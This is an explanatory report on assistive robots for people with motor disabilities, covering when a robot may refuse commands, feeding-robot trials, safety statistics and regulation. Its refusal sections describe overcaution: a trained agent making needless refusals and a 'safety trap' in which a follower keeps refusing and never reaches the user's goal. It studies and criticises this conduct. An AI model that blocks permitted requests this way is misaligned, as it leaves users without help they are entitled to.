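A guide dog is justified in refusing to step in front of a car because it can see the car and its handler can't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this difference in knowledge. A leader proposes actions, and a follower obeys or refuses. The leader knows which actions reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which are harmful. The follower gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless action. If a safe path to the goal exists, the two reach the goal when both play optimally.

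If the leader can also see the harm and wants to avoid it, they will never propose a harmful action, so the follower has nothing to refuse. Most people with severe motor disabilities are in this position, because they can see that the coffee is steaming as well as the robot can detect it. If they ask for it anyway, the question is whether the risk is worth taking, and the dignity of risk makes this mostly the user's decision.

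Service dogs differ in the same way. Hilby and McCue divide them into alert dogs, which act on something their partner has not noticed, and response dogs, which act on request. Guide dogs are alert dogs, but mobility dogs, which help people with motor disabilities, are response dogs and so offer little precedent for refusal.

In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) say that a semi-autonomous wheelchair on a congested road should brake or slow down even if there is no immediate danger and the driver keeps pressing to go on. This example shows how easily the analogy between service animals and assistive robots can be stretched, because a driver who can see the road has as much right to judge the traffic as a pedestrian does.

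*The tail shouldn't wag the dog* argues that dog-human interaction is not an ideal basis for socially assistive robots, which help people mainly through social contact. This criticism applies less to El-E, which borrowed a dog's commands and towels but was not designed as a companion. Gácsi and colleagues themselves recommend copying only some of a dog's behaviour, not its body, and accept that human interaction is often the better model. Dog owners were not keen on a replacement either, giving a median answer of 2 out of 5 when asked how far they could imagine having a robot instead of their dog.

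### When refusal is still justified

The robot sometimes has information that the user lacks. A mobile robot in the kitchen may detect a child behind it, outside the user's camera view. A force sensor can detect that the robot's arm is pressing on the user's numb leg, and a thermometer can show that soup is hotter than it looks. There may also be good reason to think the user did not mean a command, for instance if a spasm makes the user press the switch five times in a second.

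Unlike a dog, a robot can explain what it has detected. Once it has told the user that the soup is at 80 degrees, the user has the same information, and the robot has little reason left to refuse. In these cases the robot needs to pause only long enough to warn the user and get an answer. It should refuse outright when there is no time to ask, or when someone else could get hurt.

A robot can also refuse too often. In simulations for *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that always complied carried out unsafe commands 70.2 percent of the time. A simple rule that refused risky commands cut this to 25.8 percent. It refused 10.6 times per session, and 91 percent of those refusals were justified. A trained agent lowered the rate to 0.5 percent, but it refused 19.2 times per session, and only 78 percent of those refusals were justified. That is about four needless refusals per session, compared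 with about one for the simple rule.

Hornig and Mirsky describe a worse outcome, which they call a safety trap. The follower steers into a situation where no safe action leads to the goal, then keeps earning points for refusing harmful proposals. The user is unharmed but never gets what they asked for. The follower has an incentive to do this because it earns nothing for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky see the lack of a goal reward as an advantage, since the follower can concentrate on safety without knowing the goal, but an assistive robot should also get credit for finding a safe way to do what the user asked.

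A blind person whose guide dog refuses to move can drop the harness and walk on, but a person who cannot use their arms cannot pick up a cup when a robot refuses to do it. The robot therefore needs an equivalent of "hop up", the command handlers use to urge a guide dog forward. After hearing the reason for a refusal, the user should be able to insist with a signal that a spasm is unlikely to produce, such as one long press followed by two short ones. The robot should then obey unless someone else is at risk.

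## How reliability is tested and approved

A stop button or an override protects someone only if it works when they need it, which may be when they are tired and the room is dim. Developers gather evidence of reliability in stages, from simulation to years of use at home.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software handles thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Whether real food, skin and cameras behave like the simulated ones |
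| Bench trials without people | Forces, breaking points and how often the robot can spear a grape | How people react |
| Non-disabled participants | Whether people can operate the robot, and large differences between designs | Whether it works with weak signals, spasms or numb skin |
| Short laboratory sessions with users | Whether the people it is for can operate it | Whether they would still want it after a month |
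| Home deployment | Whether it works with the user's own furniture, lighting, food and caregivers | Rare injuries, or how well it would suit someone else |
| Long-term follow-up | Whether people keep using it as the arm wears and their needs change | The views of those who dropped out |

Results from one stage of testing often do not hold at the next. For example, the predicted 41 percent cut in caregiving time with a Jaco arm did not match what parents reported after years of living with it. The early stages are still necessary because testers should learn what happens when the arm loses power before anyone uses it at home.

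### Who takes part

Many robots never get past the third stage. Nanavati and colleagues report in their paper on working with users that nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the relevant disability. That figure comes from the review of 87 papers described earlier.

In the review by Nanavati and colleagues, nearly all the early studies that shaped a design included disabled people, but only 14 of the 87 papers contained such a study. Most evaluations of a finished system or component used only non-disabled people. Some of these papers described their evaluation as preliminary, but the review found only a few cases where researchers ran a follow-up study with disabled participants.

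Other researchers simulated disability with braces or blindfolds. A brace can stop an arm from moving, but it does not reproduce spasms or years of being fed by other people. The review recommends always adding studies with the robot's intended users.

People with severe motor disabilities are hard to recruit for studies. People with disabilities tend to have less access to technology, so they are harder to reach. Barriers to higher education also make them scarce among students, the group from which many laboratory studies recruit. Visiting a laboratory may mean booking a caregiver, finding a suitable vehicle and rescheduling meals, medicines and morning care. Payment for the session rarely makes up for that effort, and the extra time is hard to fit into research deadlines.

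Some teams have found ways around this. In one project that Nanavati and colleagues describe, ten people with motor impairments operated a kitchen robot from their own homes. Another team rented a booth at a German trade fair for rehabilitation and care, where 24 people with motor impairments or related disabilities tried its robot arm over four days. The hall was noisy, the wireless connection was unreliable, and the team missed potential participants every hour the robot was out of order.

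The opposite approach is to work with one or two people for years. The review points out that statisticians have methods for single-person studies, in which the participant might try two settings many times in random order. The results apply only to that participant, but this is less of a drawback when the goal is to learn how that person wants to be fed.

### Six meals on campus

The University of Washington's feeding study combined both approaches. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team worked with two community researchers who had quadriplegia. The first, Tyler Schrenk, helped the team list what can go wrong at a meal, from a cough to a failed network. He observed that users could fix many of these problems themselves if they had enough control over the robot. Schrenk died some months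 before the first planned home trial, and his friend Jonathan Ko took over his role.

The robot is a Jaco arm that holds a fork and can be mounted on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user taps a piece of food in a camera image and confirms the outline that the software draws around it. The arm spears the food, waits for the user's signal, locates the face and brings the fork to the mouth. The user can pause the arm at any time, then choose the next step or steer the arm themselves. As the fork approaches the face, the arm stops if it measures more than 1 newton of force, far below the published contact limits. It also stops if half a second passes without an all-clear from a separate safety program.

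Five participants and Ko each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. All six need help from caregivers to eat, though two can sometimes feed themselves.

| Person | Successful pickups | Median time per bite | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 19 (79%) | 2 min 26 s | 8 | 1 | D |
| 2 | 24 of 37 (65%) | 1 min 10 s | 2 | 10 | C |
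| 3 | 31 of 45 (69%) | 1 min 0 s | 7 | 7 | F |
| 4 | 30 of 34 (88%) | 1 min 10 s | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| 5 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 1 min 15 s | 5 | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | 14 of 18 (78%) | 1 min 41 s | 3 | 2 | A |

Users in an earlier study considered an 80 percent success rate at picking up food good enough for practical use. The University of Washington says the robot is about that accurate with main dishes, but across all six meals it succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts, or 75 percent. It was better at delivering the food. The fork stopped where the person could eat from it 94 percent of the time for the first participant and every time for the other five.

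The users dealt with 47 problems themselves, for example by retrying a missed bite or undoing a mistaken click. Nearly half came from one meal, when pop-up windows kept covering the app. Researchers stepped in 24 times, or about once every six bites, to move the plate, straighten the fork or restart a program. Someone eating alone would have been stuck at many of those points.

Most of the six users rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence, and five were confident that they would remain safe. One man gave the robot an F. He already had his own way of feeding himself and thought the robot would be more useful to people who didn't.

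### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days. He has a C2 injury and operates his phone with a joystick in his mouth. He cannot sit up on consecutive days, so he ate some meals in his wheelchair and others in bed. He fed himself at all ten meals. The robot picked up at least 80 percent of bites by itself at five of the meals and delivered at least 80 percent by itself at six. For the others, Ko did part of the work.

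Ko's flat was harder for the robot than the campus had been. Light reflecting off his forehead confused the face detection, so he had a caregiver put a cap on his head. The detection was still unreliable, and he stopped using it because he did not want the fork coming near his eyes. Instead, he changed the arm's resting position so that one button press would turn a single joint and bring the fork straight to his mouth, a solution the researchers had not thought of.

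Pickups failed for other reasons. The camera mount had been damaged on the way to Ko's home, and a tilt of only three degrees could put the fork 5 millimetres off centre, enough to make food roll away. Sometimes the software could not find an acceptable path to the plate. Ko might then steer the arm to a better starting point and let the software continue, or let the software move the arm above the food and finish the pickup under manual control.

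Nanavati and colleagues draw three lessons:

1. **Homes differ in too many ways to plan for, so users must be able to adjust the robot.** Ko could try out each change at once, which helped him find settings that worked. But he wanted the software to handle the map of obstacles, and no setting stopped the fork from approaching at eye level.
2. **Things will go wrong, so users need several levels of control.** Ko said he would have been frustrated by a robot that kept repeating a failed movement, but he could take over.
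3. **The benefit depends on the situation.** Ko could eat while watching television, while a caregiver ate with him or while she did the laundry. He could not eat while working, because he writes by dictation and could not read while watching the arm. He liked the robot best at dinner, when he was not in a hurry.

A thesis from the same project, *Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots*, adds a fourth lesson, to work with users and the other people involved.

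An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised Ko from "dependent" at meals to needing only supervision. But his success is close to a best case. He had helped to develop the robot, as had the two people who used FEAST at home with theirs. Researchers also set up Ko's robot before every meal, and he could steer the fork precisely with his mouth. Someone who could operate only one switch would have had far fewer ways to correct the robot when it failed, so its own success rate matters much more for them.

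Ko's caregivers worried about the foods the robot could not pick up and the time it took to set up. Ko said it would be reasonable for them to feed him themselves if setup took too long.

### A Swiss arm that people used less than hoped

The Swiss trial mentioned earlier tests a wheelchair-mounted arm where people live, in their own homes, nursing homes or rehabilitation centres. The protocol by Fosbrooke and colleagues allows for up to 15 people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, who use the arm for six days in a row after at least 45 minutes of training. The arm is a prototype with a camera near its gripper and does part of the reaching and grasping by itself. Users control it by touch, by voice or with their wheelchair's joystick.

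Participants try to pick something up, take a drink and press a button, first without the arm, then after training, and again after the six days. The arm counts as feasible if participants can do at least two of the three tasks independently in at least 70 percent of attempts, find the arm reasonably usable and report no excessive workload.

This standard is sensible for a prototype but low for a device a person relies on. An arm that never managed to give anyone a drink could still pass on the other two tasks. At a 70 percent success rate, someone who drinks eight times a day would have two or three failed attempts daily. The criteria also don't cover whether the arm did things the way the user wanted, although the interviews after the trial may reveal this.

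Recruitment began in April 2025. In June 2026, Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Thinking technology together* (2026) reported that people had tested the arm at home over several months and used it less than the team had hoped. They found it too big and too complicated. These are probably the protocol's first results, since the article describes the same university's arm, but it gives no figures and does not name the protocol.

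The arm had won the jury prize at the 2024 Cybathlon, but that evidently did not make it worth using every day. The team has since gone back to asking people what they need. At a workshop, participants stressed spontaneous wishes such as getting a coffee, opening a window or picking something up off the floor.

### How many clean bites are enough

Injuries should be far rarer than missed bites, which makes them much harder to measure. Suppose every bite has the same probability $p$ of hurting the user, and a trial of $n$ bites hurts nobody. The probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ that would produce a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

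$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

| Bites without harm | The true rate could still be | At 90 bites a day, one harm every |
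|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.1 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 11 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 111 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 10 years |

A bumped lip every 111 days might be acceptable, but choking that often would not be. Even 30,000 bites are more than a research team can easily observe. At the pace of the Washington campus meals, where 137 bites took about five hours, observing them would take nearly 1,100 hours. If one bite in the trial hurt someone, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, and the team would need about 47,000 bites to show the same rate.

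*Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, Osal and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-week, manufacturer-run trial of Obi, a feeding robot already on sale. Fifteen users aged 7 to 67 completed it, each eating at least five meals with the robot in their usual surroundings. The adults and older teenagers gave it an average usability score of 83 out of 100, and there were no adverse events. At 30 bites per meal, 75 meals would total 2,250 bites. Having no adverse events in that many bites rules out only harm rates above about 1 in 750 bites, which is one harm every eight days for someone who takes 90 bites a day.

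Even this is optimistic, because bites are not independent. A person who swallows safely once will probably do so again, so another thousand of their bites adds little evidence about someone with a weaker swallow. If researchers count people instead of bites, 15 unharmed users are still consistent with harm to up to 18 percent of similar users in their first week.

Developers can learn more from each trial by counting near misses, such as forces that came close to the limit, and by provoking faults on a test bench. The rest of the evidence has to come after the robot goes on sale. A hundred users eating 90 bites a day would produce 30,000 bites in less than four days. But those bites provide safety evidence only if someone records the injuries, and a user who cannot type or speak clearly may not report them. The first customers are also taking part in a safety test, and the manufacturer should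 tell them that.

### When the robot keeps learning

The calculation assumes that the robot stays the same throughout. The Washington robot did not quite do so. It chose among seven ways of spearing food and updated its estimates as it went, using a method called LinUCB. The method picks the movement $a$ with the highest score

$$\hat{r}_a + c\,\sigma_a$$

where $\hat{r}_a$ is the movement's estimated chance of success, $\sigma_a$ is the uncertainty of that estimate and $c$ sets how much the robot experiments. If a familiar movement scores $0.70 + 0.05$ and a less familiar one $0.60 + 0.20$, the robot tries the second. At the plate, the usual cost of a bad experiment is a dropped carrot. The same method at the mouth would be experimenting on the user.

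Every update makes the earlier tests less relevant. Suppose a robot has delivered 30,000 bites without harm, and then an update raises its rate of harm from 1 in 100,000 bites to 1 in 1,000. The user can now expect the first injury after about 11 days, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier record. Personalisation similarly makes results from one home less relevant to another, because robots that have adapted to different owners are no longer samples of the same machine.

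One remedy is to keep some parts fixed. The Washington robot's force limits and stop program did not depend on what it learned about spearing food, so bench tests of those parts remained valid. FEAST similarly let users change settings only within limits the researchers had set.

Limits on individual settings do not remove the need for testing, because settings interact. A robot that has learned to move faster will still stop when contact reaches the same force, but it may hit harder before it stops. Ten settings with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, too many to test one by one, so the manufacturer has to find and test the worst ones. Changes to the software itself are safer when released as occasional versions, each of which has to pass the same set of recorded and staged situations before it reaches users.

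### Which rules apply in December 2026

The rules depend largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. The Swiss ethics committees decided that the wheelchair arm trial fell outside the country's Human Research Act, partly because it involved no medical product. So the researchers did not need formal ethics approval, though they committed to following the usual ethical standards. Obi is a much simpler machine, but it is a medical device in both the United States and the European Union.

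| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition under revision, with a final draft in the approval phase by June 2026 | None required, since the standard is voluntary |
| US medical-device rules | In force, with feeding robots such as Obi in class I | Usually none for class I |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force, with Obi in class I | None for most class I devices |
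| EU Machinery Regulation | Replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 | Required for safety functions that keep learning |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, with rules for high-risk AI in products due on 2 August 2028 | Depends on the rules for the product |

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots. Its revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends it to service robots in homes and businesses but excludes medical uses. The standard for factory robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes aids for physically impaired people. A robot arm sold as a medical device therefore falls outside both, and its manufacturer would use medical standards such as IEC 80601-2-78, which covers robots that compensate for impaired movement.

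An earlier draft of the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has sections on physical contact, stopping, mental stress and autonomous decisions. It also has developers consider how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. For someone who cannot move away, developers should nearly always conclude that the harm is unavoidable.

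**US device rules.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Obi is in the lowest, class I, as a "daily activity assist device". Devices of this type normally go on sale without an FDA review, but a robot that works in a fundamentally different way from existing ones may need clearance first. When the FDA does review a device, it can also approve a plan for future software changes, including how the manufacturer will test each one. This suits robots that learn, but the FDA does not review such plans for class I robots that are exempt.

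The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products that compensate for a disability. The manufacturer of a class I device must document its safety and performance, then declare that it complies. An independent body checks devices in the higher classes. Obi's class I status therefore means that regulators consider this type of device low-risk, but it is little evidence of how reliably Obi fills the spoon. Users complained that the spoon sometimes came up empty.

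The Machinery Regulation will apply to robots sold as machines, and in part to medical devices that are also machines. It requires an independent assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning and keeps changing its own behaviour. A program that learned when to stop the fork near someone's face would probably need this assessment, while one that learned which vegetable the person likes to eat first would not.

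The EU's AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI affects the product's safety or is itself the product, and if the law already requires an independent body to assess that product. The high-risk rules would therefore usually not apply to a class I feeding robot. For medical devices in higher classes, the requirements include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them by a year.

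Since August 2026, an organisation using a robot that infers emotions from the user's face has had to tell the people exposed to it. A care home with a feeding system like CRAFTT might have to explain this to residents.

### Safety tests and the user's wishes

All of these routes mainly concern physical safety and whether the product does what its manufacturer intended. None requires testing whether the robot does what its particular user wants. A robot could meet the requirements and still bring the wrong drink or take over from someone who wanted to steer.

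Some rules and guidance partly address whether a robot behaves as its user wants. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines, where relevant, to communicate their next actions in a way people can understand, which gives the user a chance to object. Usability tests involve real users, and Fairman and colleagues cite FDA guidance that recommends at least 15 people from each user group. But these tests mostly check whether people can operate the device safely and successfully, and someone can do that even if the robot keeps standing too close to them.

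Testing whether a robot does what its user wants would take many fewer trials than testing for rare injuries, because mistakes about what people want are far more common. Participants could say beforehand what they want, how they want it done and which parts they want to control, as people in the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues named the bite they wanted. The tester would then compare these answers with a recording of what the robot did. Asking only afterwards would be less reliable, since some of the older adults in the BRIDGE study felt a change in force that had not happened.

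If 15 people each did 20 tasks and the robot got all 300 right, its average error rate for people like these would probably be below 1 percent. It would almost certainly get some wrong, and the kinds of mistake would be informative. A robot that fetches the right cup 98 percent of the time but takes over unasked in a third of tasks has a problem that its success rate does not measure. The tester would also need to repeat the test after a few months, because the users' wishes may have changed and a robot that learns will have changed.
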